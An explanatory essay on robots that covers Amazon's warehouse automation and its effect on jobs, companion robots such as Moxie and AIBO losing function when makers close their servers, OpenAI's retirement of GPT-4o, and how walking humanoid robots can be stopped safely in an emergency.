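Amazon began using warehouse robots on a large scale after it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012. Kiva's wheeled machines slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the product. In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, along with software that directs the robots' traffic and should cut their travel time by 10% (Field Technologies Online, *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet*, 2025).

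Amazon's demand for these robots depends on shoppers' demand for parcels. Shoppers never see the robots, so they can't tire of them. Amazon's managers could have tired of the robots over the past 13 years, but they have kept adding to the fleet.

Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) relays the main figures from internal Amazon documents that the *New York Times* reported on in October 2025. Amazon's automation team thought robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need by 2027. That would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. The long-term aim was to automate 75% of operations.

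Shibu (2025), in *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*, adds that avoided hires would reach 600,000 by 2033, and that Amazon expected to save $12.6 billion in labour costs between 2025 and 2027. The figures are at least consistent with each other. If avoided hires rise steadily from zero to 160,000 over three years, Amazon avoids paying for 240,000 years of work. The saving is then $52,500 per year of work, a plausible cost for a warehouse worker with benefits.

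Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete and misleading picture because they reflected one team's view, not the company's overall hiring plans. A reporter for Fortune (2025) asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as robots spread. Brady said it could have "a thousand or more", because robots let a warehouse handle more orders, and more orders bring more errors and unusual cases for people to sort out.

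Brady's answer and the leaked plan are more compatible than they seem. Suppose orders double and robots handle all the extra work. The warehouse still has its 1,000 employees, as Brady says, but Amazon has avoided hiring another 1,000. That counts as displacement if we compare the future workforce with the one Amazon would have had without robots, but not if we compare it with today's.

The staffing figures so far fit both accounts. Amazon had about 1.56 million employees in mid-2025 and about 1.58 million at the end of the year. But the average Amazon site had 670 employees in 2024, the fewest in 16 years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited in *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (Shibu, 2025). Robots may explain only part of that, since opening many small delivery sites also lowers the average.

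In the same analysis, packages per employee rose from 175 in 2015 to about 3,870 in 2024. That 22-fold increase is far too large for robots alone to have caused. The *Journal* counted packages that Amazon shipped itself, and in 2015 Amazon left most deliveries to outside carriers, so much of the rise comes from Amazon taking over its own deliveries.

### What Amazon dropped, and what its robots still can't do

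Amazon also gets rid of robots. In October 2025 it introduced Blue Jay, a system of ceiling-mounted arms that could sort and handle several packages at once. Amazon had developed it in about a year, compared with more than three years for its earlier arms Robin and Sparrow. In a note added on 25 February 2026 to its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon said it no longer used Blue Jay in operations but would keep using the technology behind it.

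BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes the end of Blue Jay to cost, deployment problems and changing priorities. TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* also cites people briefed on the project, who described manufacturing difficulties. Blue Jay was one of Amazon's newest and most advanced machines and lasted about four months, while the much simpler wheeled robots that carry shelves have stayed in use for over a decade. Amazon evidently doesn't prefer the most advanced machine when a simpler one is more profitable, which is a problem for the reply from the market.

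In October 2026 Amazon still had over a million robots, but most of them only move things. It had just a few thousand arms that can pick up products or packages, according to an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, who runs the robotics division. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos y no* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and is building robot factories in Texas and Indiana.

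Picking shows why rescue time matters so much. Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that give it a sense of touch, takes products from shelves that people can reach only by climbing or crouching. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, gives results for January to March 2025. The robot succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 actual picks, or 90.9%. But it never attempted about 19.4% of requests, because its software couldn't work out how to do them. Taking both into account, it completed about

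$$0.806 \times 0.909 \approx 73\%$$

of the requests, if it attempted all the rest. People had to handle roughly one request in four, and a wheeled robot had to carry the whole set of shelves to them. Amazon plans to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, so it presumably expects this share to fall or thinks the robot is worth having anyway.

Robots also change the work that people still do. BTW Media argues that Amazon's machines have replaced miles of walking with maintenance, monitoring and dealing with exceptions. A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that the robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and that faster work seems to explain some of the increase. Unless workers'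 dislike of that pace raises Amazon's costs, for example because more workers quit, it doesn't affect the company's decision to keep the robots.

### What industrial robots have done to jobs

Amazon's documents describe one company's plan. Economists studying how robots affect jobs overall have mostly looked at industrial robots, which have been common in factories for decades. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body whose data many of these studies use, counted a record 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, about ten times the number of humanoids shipped since the start of 2025. China had about 2 million industrial robots in use by 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

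These numbers imply that about 190,000 robots left service in 2025, or 4% of those in use at the start of the year. That would be a low abandonment rate for household robots, but it isn't good evidence of how long factories keep theirs, because the IFR has traditionally estimated the number in use by assuming that each robot stays in service for 12 years.

The best-known estimate of the effect on jobs is by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They studied the United States from 1990 to 2007. They couldn't simply compare firms with and without robots, because a growing firm may buy robots and hire people at the same time. They compared 722 local labour markets instead, according to how exposed each one was:

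$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i s_i\, r_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of local workers in industry $i$ before the robots arrived, and $r_i$ is the number of robots that the industry added per thousand workers, adjusted for the industry's own growth. Suppose, for example, that carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 20% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 2, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.1. If robots eliminate jobs, employment should do worse in the first town.

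American firms' purchases might still reflect American conditions, such as a shortage of workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measured $r_i$ in five European countries that were ahead of the US in using robots. They also checked that the more exposed areas weren't already following a different trend before 1990, and allowed for other causes of job losses, such as imports from China.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.39 percentage points in an affected area, relative to other areas. The national effect was smaller, about 0.2 points, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and services, where factory workers have less to spend. Wages fell by 0.42% nationally.

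The local effect comes directly from the data, but the national one also depends on a model of how regions trade with each other. The comparison also depends heavily on car towns, because carmakers bought a large share of the robots. Any other trouble in American car manufacturing that the researchers missed could therefore look like an effect of robots.

American firms installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). If each robot displaced 3.3 jobs, that would mean about 125,000 jobs lost, or less than 0.1% of American employment. The true figure could easily be lower, since many new robots replace old ones. The estimate also leaves out most of Amazon's machines, because the IFR counts only arms and similar manipulators as industrial robots. Applying the same ratio to Amazon's million robots would give 3.3 million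 lost jobs, about twice the company's workforce, so the ratio doesn't work for robots that move shelves.

Other studies find smaller losses, or none. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of the hours fell. *Robots and Employment* (Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito, 2024) found that employment in Japan rose as robots became cheaper. Japanese manufacturers exported much of what they made, so robots may have helped them win sales and jobs from competitors abroad.

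Studies of individual firms show how that can happen within one country. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots later employed more people, while manufacturers without robots lost jobs. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found the same pattern in France in *Competing with Robots*, but there the competitors' losses outweighed the adopters' gains. So even if Brady is right that a robotic warehouse employs as many people as before, robots could still reduce employment in retail as a whole, because Amazon's growth takes customers from shops that employ more people per sale.

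The study most relevant to Amazon's plan is *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues (2021). It used a method similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's to study the years 1994 to 2014 in Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but business services grew enough that total employment didn't fall. Workers already in the factories were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work for the same employer. The manufacturing jobs disappeared because firms hired fewer young people. Amazon's automation team similarly proposed to save labour by not hiring.

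## Companion robots whose makers closed the servers

Some families have lost companion robots they still wanted, unlike Walmart and the Henn-na Hotel, which got rid of robots they no longer wanted. In December 2024 the American start-up Embodied told parents that Moxie, its $799 talking robot for children, would probably stop working within days.

### What runs in the body and what runs on the servers

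Moxie is about 35 centimetres tall. Its body contains four microphones, a loudspeaker, a two-megapixel camera and a rotating head with an animated face, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. These parts let it pick up speech, talk and move, but most of the software that chose its words ran elsewhere. An exchange with a child went roughly like this:

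1. The microphones pick up the child's voice, and the robot sends the speech over the home's Wi-Fi.
2. Software on a server turns the speech into text.
3. A large language model, also on a server, writes a reply, drawing on what the system has stored about the child.
4. A filter checks that the conversation stays on subjects suitable for children.
5. The reply goes back to the robot, which speaks it and moves its face and body to match.

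HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* says that Moxie's language models and filter both ran in the cloud. Embodied said the robot handled much of its data locally, but Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* (2023) warned that the robot also shared what children said and did with companies such as Google and OpenAI. Moxie therefore depended on other firms' computers as well as Embodied's.

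A service shutdown removes steps 2 to 4. The motors, loudspeaker and screen still work, but no reply reaches them. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Moxie could do little more than blink without the servers. The owner of such a robot can always turn it off but depends on the maker to keep it running.

Makers put the language model on a server because a large one needs more computing power than a small battery-powered body can easily supply. The drawback is that the maker keeps paying after the sale. If running the service costs a fixed amount $F$ a year for staff and systems, plus $v$ for each robot in use, then with $N$ robots in use the yearly cost of each one is

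$$v + \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose the fixed yearly cost $F$ is \$1 million and the yearly cost per robot $v$ is \$50 (both figures are invented). With 10,000 robots in use, each costs \$150 a year to run. If 8,000 owners get bored and stop using theirs, each remaining robot costs \$550. A robot can therefore be switched off while its owner still enjoys it, because too many other owners have lost interest and the rest can't cover the cost of the service.

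A maker that charges only once, at the sale, also spends the most on its most devoted customers. A monthly fee helps if enough people pay it. Fortune (2021) reports that Moxie's first buyers paid nearly $1,500 plus a subscription.

### The closure of Embodied

Embodied released Moxie in 2020 for children aged five to ten. The robot told jokes, played games, led children through "missions" and held open-ended conversations. Embodied marketed it especially to families of children with autism, anxiety or attention disorders, and claimed that its own clinical studies showed benefits. Reviews of research on such robots have found small samples and too little data to establish a lasting therapeutic effect, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site.

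The children's reactions varied even within one family. Inc. Russia describes a ten-year-old in New York, Xander, who told Moxie about Minecraft and his toy collection and went to it when he wanted to talk. His older brother Aidan got little from it because the robot handled his speech poorly and its pauses annoyed him.

Embodied explained the closure in a notice to customers, Embodied's *Closing FAQs*. A lead investor had been ready to complete a funding round but withdrew at the last minute, and the company couldn't find another in time. The notice also told parents that:

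- Moxie would do nothing interactive once the servers closed, and nobody could reproduce their work locally.
- Repairs, warranties, customer support and the parents' app would all end.
- Embodied couldn't offer refunds. If somebody bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days.
- Anyone who had bought a Moxie on credit would have to deal with the lender.
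- The terms of service let Embodied end the service at any time without notice, so it was giving this notice as a courtesy.

Embodied included a letter to help parents explain the news to their children. It came from the "Global Robotics Lab", the fictional organisation Moxie belonged to in the company's stories for children.

Refunds depend on whether the maker has money left. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that when Amazon closed the service behind the business version of Astro, its wheeled patrol robot, in September 2024, it refunded customers the full $2,350 and added a $300 credit. Amazon could easily afford this, but Embodied had raised only $19 million since 2016, according to PitchBook data cited in Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*.

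Owners posted videos of their goodbyes to Moxie, some with children in tears. One woman asked her robot, "When they turn you off, should I just keep you on my shelf?" These videos show that some people were very attached to Moxie, but not how many, because families who had already stopped using theirs had no reason to film a goodbye.

The offers that owners made are better evidence of demand. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said that parents had proposed subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered, and that some people had suggested buying the company. But an offer on social media doesn't commit anyone to pay, and Embodied seems not to have published how many robots it had sold or were in use. The company relied on investors' money, so it evidently didn't have enough paying customers to cover its costs.

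Marion Kern, a Viennese psychologist whom Heise interviewed, expected losing Moxie to be hardest on autistic children. She said any break in habit puts them under great stress, and a different robot wouldn't be an effective replacement. She was giving her clinical judgement before the servers closed, and didn't base it on a study of Moxie's users.

### OpenMoxie

Later in December, a group of Embodied's former engineers announced OpenMoxie, a free program that runs on a computer in the owner's home and does part of the servers' work. Embodied had wrongly said that nobody could replace the servers. Inc. Russia names Justin Beghtol, Embodied's chief technology officer, as OpenMoxie's creator.

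The replacement program needed Embodied's help because a Moxie would connect only to the company's own servers. Embodied had to keep those servers running long enough for owners to download an update that let the robot connect to a computer on the home network. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the program in January 2025, said the servers would close by 30 January. The robots thus got more than seven weeks beyond 10 December, when Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) described them as about to lose their connection.

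The update worked for some owners. In *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a discussion on an owners' forum, the administrator, Chris, reports connecting both of his robots to Embodied's servers for the update. Another owner's update reached 10% and fell back to zero, a third couldn't get the robot onto Wi-Fi, and a fourth had moved house and missed the deadline. Chris thought most robots used until about late February had probably received the software anyway. Six Degrees of Robotics claims that many users missed the update, but gives no number. A buyer's guide on the same forum, *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*, warns that a second-hand Moxie without the update "might be a brick".

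Even a successful installation gave families less than they had bought. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reports that the announced aim was "basic functionality". The usual setup still sends the conversation to a commercial language model that requires an account, so the robot now depends on another company instead of Embodied. Embodied also offered no support and no guarantee that the software was secure or complied with the law. Parents who had paid for a supervised toy were now responsible for running the server and for what the language model told their child.

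A new company, Moxie Robots, then tried to revive the original service. Kush Taneja, who had earlier founded a payments company for teenagers in India, started it in 2025, according to Moxie Robots' *About Us*. The company bought the rights to Moxie, offered to reactivate existing robots for $39 a month or $348 a year, and sold leftover new ones for $499. At the yearly rate, an owner's fees would equal Moxie's original $799 price after about two years and four months.

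Embodied hadn't passed on its data, so Moxie Robots told parents that a revived robot would have no memory of their child or of past conversations. This mattered more than it would for a toy, because the accumulated memory was part of what the family had lost. A much smaller break in continuity had confused the older owner described earlier, whose robot's day count restarted after a replacement.

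Inc. Russia reports that the new company later announced it was closing too, and told users to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie. Robots could still run on this volunteer-made program after both companies had failed to keep the service going. Each additional user costs the volunteers almost nothing.

### AIBO, which needed no servers

Sony's robot dog AIBO ran almost entirely on a processor in its body and software on a memory card, so Sony had no server to close. Sony put it on sale in 1999 for 250,000 yen (then about $2,000), and Japanese buyers bought the first 3,000 in about 20 minutes.

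Sony sold about 150,000 AIBOs before it stopped making them in 2006, while it was cutting unprofitable businesses. The robots in people's homes kept working, and Sony repaired them until 2014, when it closed its repair service because it was running out of parts. After that, a worn joint or a dead battery could put an AIBO out of use for good.

Some owners took their AIBOs to A-Fun, a repair company started by former Sony employees. The spare parts had to come from other AIBOs. From 2015 a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held funerals for donated robots before A-Fun dismantled them. By the spring of 2018 the temple had held services for about 800.

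The funerals show that attachment can long outlast the novelty effect, since some of these dogs were well over ten years old. But the 800 dogs given funerals were only about 0.5% of the AIBOs sold. Many other owners may have been attached to theirs without sending it to a temple, and many may have forgotten they had one. We can't tell from the funerals which group was larger.

In January 2018 Sony began selling a new model of its robot dog, aibo, for 198,000 yen. Buyers also needed a plan that cost 90,000 yen for three years and connected the dog to Sony's servers, where part of its learning takes place. The new dog can adapt to its family in ways the 1999 AIBO couldn't. But while owners of the 1999 model had to worry only about mechanical wear, Sony can end some of the new dog's functions by closing a service.

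### Jibo, Neato and the Roomba

The case of Jibo, a swivelling table-top robot developed by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, was closer to Moxie's. Its backers paid about $3.7 million in a 2014 crowdfunding campaign, but most waited until 2017 for their robots. By then it cost $899 and competed with smart speakers from Amazon and Google that cost far less and could do more. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in 2018. In March 2019, Jibos played their owners a recorded farewell saying that the servers would soon be switched off, and then danced.

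Neato made robot vacuums, which can do their job without holding a conversation. Its German parent, Vorwerk, closed the business in 2023 and promised to keep the servers running for at least five years, but shut them down in late 2025. Owners lost the app and the functions that depended on it, such as remote control, but could still start a clean by pressing the button on the robot.

A Roomba could still clean without iRobot's servers, which stayed on through the company's bankruptcy and takeover. The owner could start it with the Clean button, and even a Roomba that maps the home could work out where it was, because its navigation software runs on the robot itself. The owner would probably lose the app's schedules, voice commands and the option to send the robot to a particular room.

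| Robot | What the owner keeps without the maker's servers |
|---|---|
| Moxie | Almost nothing, unless the owner installs OpenMoxie |
| Jibo | Some movement, but little conversation |
| Neato and Roomba | Cleaning at the press of a button |
| AIBO, 1999–2006 | Everything, until a part fails |

Companion robots do worst when servers close because conversation is their main function and needs the most computing. Makers can partly design around this. Lacsina's *Roomba creator unveils furry AI robot built for companionship* reports that Colin Angle, formerly of iRobot, unveiled a furry companion in 2026, the Familiar, that does most of its processing in its body. It communicates by movement and sound instead of speech, so it doesn't need a language model to produce dialogue. Angle also plans to charge a subscription, according to Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again*, and buyers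 should ask what the robot will still do if they stop paying or his company closes.

In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the repair company iFixit and others asked the US Federal Trade Commission for rules on "software tethering", in which a device depends on software that its maker controls elsewhere. According to Popular Science, they wanted makers to guarantee a minimum period of support and to keep a product's main functions working without the internet. A support guarantee would have given Neato's owners something to enforce when Vorwerk broke its promise, but it would have done little for Moxie's owners, because Moxie's maker had run out of money. Six Degrees of Robotics proposes an escrow arrangement, in which makers deposit what others would need to run the robot with an independent party that releases it if the maker fails. That would have suited Moxie's owners better, since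 they had to rely on the engineers' goodwill.

### Luka: keeping a robot that nobody needs

In all these cases, the maker decided when owners lost functions. Families with Luka, an owl-shaped robot that reads picture books aloud, could decide for themselves what to do with a robot that still worked. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao Zhao and Rhonda McEwen returned in 2025 to 19 of the 20 Toronto-area families whose use of Luka they had studied in 2021. The children, aged three to six in the first study, were now seven to ten, old enough to read for themselves.

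Eighteen of the 19 families still had their Luka robot, but their use of it fell sharply after the first year and then levelled off at a low rate. Ten families still had it tell stories or entertain people now and then, often for a younger sibling. Others played music on it, or just kept it on a shelf with the child's old books.

Disuse and disposal are therefore separate decisions, and they happen at very different rates. If one family in 19 gives up its robot over four years, the yearly rate of disposal is

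$$1 - \left(\tfrac{18}{19}\right)^{1/4} \approx 1.3\%.$$

If we count only the ten storytelling families as users, the yearly rate of falling out of use is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{19}\right)^{1/4} \approx 15\%.$$

The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because a family that only plays music on the robot is still using it. Both figures come from a tiny sample and rely on what families remembered, with no usage records for the later years. But the gap is large enough that a survey asking people whether they owned a Luka would badly overstate the installed base.

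Twelve families expressed affection for Luka or worried about its welfare. One nine-year-old boy cried "He's dead! We killed him!" when the robot's battery ran flat, and calmed down when it started up again. His mother kept it charged from then on. Other parents valued Luka mainly as a memento, and one compared throwing it away to throwing away a gift. The interviewers asked directly about attachment and what the robot symbolised, which may have led people to describe stronger feelings than they would have mentioned unprompted.

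The one family that parted with its Luka was moving to a smaller flat. The daughter had always treated the robot as a tool and had stopped using it by the age of seven, so the family gave it to a younger cousin. In an article for a general audience, republished by Stuff, Zhao writes that a family held a small "retirement ceremony" before giving the robot to a cousin. The paper's account of the handover is much plainer, and elsewhere the paper describes the same family as displaying the robot under a name plaque, so the details about this household aren't reliable.

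Luka's basic functions didn't need a server, so the families could use it a little, or not at all, for years. Such light use is expensive to support with a cloud service. The service's records also mislead the maker about how much people care. A robot that a family hasn't switched on for six months looks abandoned, but the child may still be upset to learn that it will never speak again.

### GPT-4o: the same decision without a robot

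On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and, without notice, removed the ChatGPT menu that had let users choose GPT-4o, an older language model. Many people liked GPT-4o for its warm style, and many complained that GPT-5 was colder. Some described losing a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of warning before any future removal.

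At the end of January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could easily have meant hundreds of thousands of people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had ended free users' access to the model the previous August.

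The protests delayed the withdrawal by six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had a reason to listen, because the people complaining were paying customers who could leave. Embodied was closing, so it had no future sales to lose by upsetting its customers. A shutdown hurts attached users in either case, but only a maker that expects to stay in business stands to lose much from their distress.

Unlike Embodied with Moxie, OpenAI could also have afforded to keep GPT-4o running. It preferred to concentrate on newer models that most people were already using, including the kind of improved product that buyers will want, according to the reply from the market. Users who disagreed couldn't run a substitute server at home, because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

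## The stop button on a walking robot

A bored owner can have a humanoid sit down and then turn off the power. Switching it off safely is harder when the robot is walking towards somebody or has developed a fault, because a robot on two legs falls over without power.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only two of them for that purpose:

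| Stop category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The control system brings the machine to a halt and the power stays on | On | No |

After a Category 2 stop, a machine stays still only while its control system holds it in place. If that system fails, the motors can move again, so a Category 2 stop is poorly suited to emergencies.

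Category 0 works well for a factory arm. The manual for an ABB industrial arm controller describes a power failure as a Category 0 stop, in which the arm halts immediately with its brakes on. Springs usually hold such brakes on and electricity releases them, so losing power applies them. The arm's base is bolted to the floor, and the arm can stay in that position for years without energy or software.

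Ding, Cui and colleagues at the engineering company Siemens call a machine like this "fail-passive" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). They argue that safety standards for machinery assume this property and that a walking humanoid lacks it.

### How hard a biped falls

A biped stays upright because its controller measures how the body is tilting and adjusts the joints many times a second, or makes the robot take a step when adjusting them isn't enough. Cutting the power stops these corrections immediately. The emergency stop on the biped Kangaroo cuts the power, and the *Emergency Halt Procedure* in its documentation warns that the robot's legs will go limp and it will collapse under its own weight. Users should attach it to a safety crane before they press the button.

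A robot with mass $m$ and its centre of mass at height $h$ can release the energy

$$E = mgh,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, that is $60 \times 9.81 \times 0.9$, or about 530 joules. A 60 kg sack dropped from that height would land at 4.2 metres a second. The figure is slightly too high for a robot, since its centre of mass is still some way above the floor when it is lying down. Walking adds fairly little: at 1.5 metres a second, the energy of forward motion is about 68 joules. Halving the weight halves the energy of the fall, which is a good reason to make a household robot as light as NEO, at about 30 kg.

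Locking the joints, as brakes do on a factory arm, doesn't solve the problem. A limp robot crumples roughly where it stands, but a rigid one tips over like a felled tree, and its head travels fastest. If we treat the robot as a uniform rod of length $L$ pivoting at its feet, the energy released by the fall turns into rotation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mgL = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}mL^2\right)\omega^2.$$

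Here $\omega$ is the speed of rotation just before impact. The top of the rod hits the ground at $\omega L = \sqrt{3gL}$, or 7.3 metres a second for a robot 1.8 metres tall. An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.9 metres a second.

Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, writes in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a robot's fall after someone presses the stop button may be more dangerous than whatever made them press it. He would rather have robots slow down, change course or pause, using safety systems that take account of their surroundings. He has a commercial interest in this view, but his point about falls doesn't depend on it. Whether to cut the power depends on who is nearby. A fall may well be the lesser harm if the robot is crushing someone's hand, but it could easily be worse if the robot has only wandered off course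 next to a child.

### Stopping on two feet

The obvious alternative is to have the robot stop walking and stand. Ding and colleagues built a test cell for this around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, which carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. The cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anything passing through) guarded its open side. A stop works like this:

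1. Someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety-rated controller outside the robot registers this and sends a stop message by radio.
3. Software on the robot's own computer receives the message and tells the walking controller to halt.
4. The walking controller brings the robot to a balanced standstill.
5. The robot stays there until a person has dealt with the cause and acknowledged a reset.

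The robot also halts if it loses contact with the outside controller. Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the G1 came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The team left the system's reliability and a full set of stopping distances to later work.

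How long a walking robot takes to stop depends partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can knock it over. Stopping a factory arm sooner doesn't make it fall.

It is unclear which stop category this halt belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to Category 1, but they haven't established whether or when the power goes off. If the robot keeps balancing, the halt better fits Category 2, which the existing rules don't allow as an emergency stop. According to the manual for another humanoid, the GR1 (FFTAI's *After Operation Completion*), a "Stand" button on the remote control pauses the robot. A separate emergency stop is for abnormal movement, electrical faults or a robot that is about to fall.

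### Kneeling, sinking and keeping people away

A robot that knelt or sat down before its power went off would fit Category 1 properly. Lowering the 60 kg robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres would also reduce the energy it could release in a fall to about 235 joules, and a robot that is stable in its new position may not fall any further. But kneeling takes time, needs clear floor, and doesn't suit a robot carrying something heavy or standing on stairs.

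Researchers have long studied how to stop a walking robot. In *Emergent stop by using preview ZMP criteria map for humanoid robot*, Takubo, Inoue and Arai adjusted a robot's gait according to when the stop command arrived, so that it could stop without falling. A robot already moving too fast to stop needs another option. More recently, researchers have also studied whether the robot should try to stay upright at all.

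Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, call a state "stoppable" if their stopping controller would bring the robot to a safe standstill before it fell. They trained the controller in simulation, along with one estimator that predicts the probability of a successful stop from the current state and another that gives a danger score based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement at the joints so that the robot sinks instead of dropping freely.

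They then started a simulated G1 in positions and at speeds taken from recordings of human movement, which it hadn't been trained on. The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second, but stopping became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres a second, a jogging pace.

A failure rate of 3.6% is about one stop in 28, far too many for a safety device without the estimators. Long and colleagues report that 99.78% of the stops the estimators approved succeeded, and that the estimators wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed. If both figures describe the same 179,650 cases, the estimators must have approved only about 113,000 stops and rejected roughly a third of those that would have worked, sending the robot into an unnecessary fall each time. Lower thresholds would prevent some of those falls, but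 the robot would also attempt more stops that fail.

The failures came mostly from violent movements. In another simulated test, Long and colleagues used 59 clips of walking, dancing, fighting and running, and triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of each. In ten attempts per clip, 45 clips produced no failures, while five failed at least seven times. They also tried five clips on a real G1. As a precaution, a robot that works near people shouldn't run or do kicks.

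Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" Their monitor predicts the answer and can trigger a stop itself before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. To train it, they replay the robot's states in simulation, start the stopping controller from each one and record whether the robot ends up standing. Most states are easy to judge, so each new round of training concentrates on those the monitor has been getting wrong. They restrict the monitor to a known task and setting, which suits a factory better than a home.

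The remaining remedy is to keep people further away. Ding and colleagues use a formula from the standard ISO 13855 for the distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

$$S = KT + C.$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres a second for someone walking. $T$ is the time the whole system needs to stop, and $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can get through the curtain before it is detected. In the worst case $T$ is about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot itself can take a full second to halt. $KT$ alone is then 1.8 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell.

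If the robot is walking towards the person at 1 metre a second, the two approach each other at 2.6 metres a second, and $KT$ grows to 2.9 metres. The formula also assumes that the robot is no longer dangerous after time $T$, but a 1.8-metre robot that topples as it stops can reach about its own height further, which brings the total to 4.7 metres. A factory may have that much room but a kitchen doesn't, and a robot that has to stay nearly five metres from people can't hand them anything.

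### When the controller is the thing that failed

A robot has to be working to kneel, stand still or sink under damping. But people press an emergency stop partly because the robot isn't working, and the fault may be in the software or sensors needed for the stop. In Long and colleagues' training set-up, the stopping controller sends speed commands to the robot's existing walking network. If that network malfunctions, better stop commands may not help. A faulty tilt sensor could give wrong readings to both the stopping controller and the estimators that check whether a stop is safe.

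Ding and colleagues compare their robot with an ordinary Siemens emergency stop circuit, which cuts the power with two monitored switches called contactors. The contactors have an estimated dangerous failure rate of $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, or one failure in about 79,000 years of continuous operation. In the humanoid, the balancing controller takes the place of the contactors, and nobody has established a comparable figure for it. The G1's computer isn't safety-rated either. The system can meet the usual requirements up to the point where it sends the stop message, but the robot's response to that message can't yet meet them.

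A separate timer can help. When somebody presses the button, the robot starts to kneel and a relay starts counting. After three seconds, say, the relay cuts the power whether or not the robot has finished. A working robot is on its knees by then, but a faulty one that is still upright falls. During the delay, a faulty robot walking at 1 metre a second can cover three metres. A shorter delay reduces that distance but gives a working robot less time to kneel.

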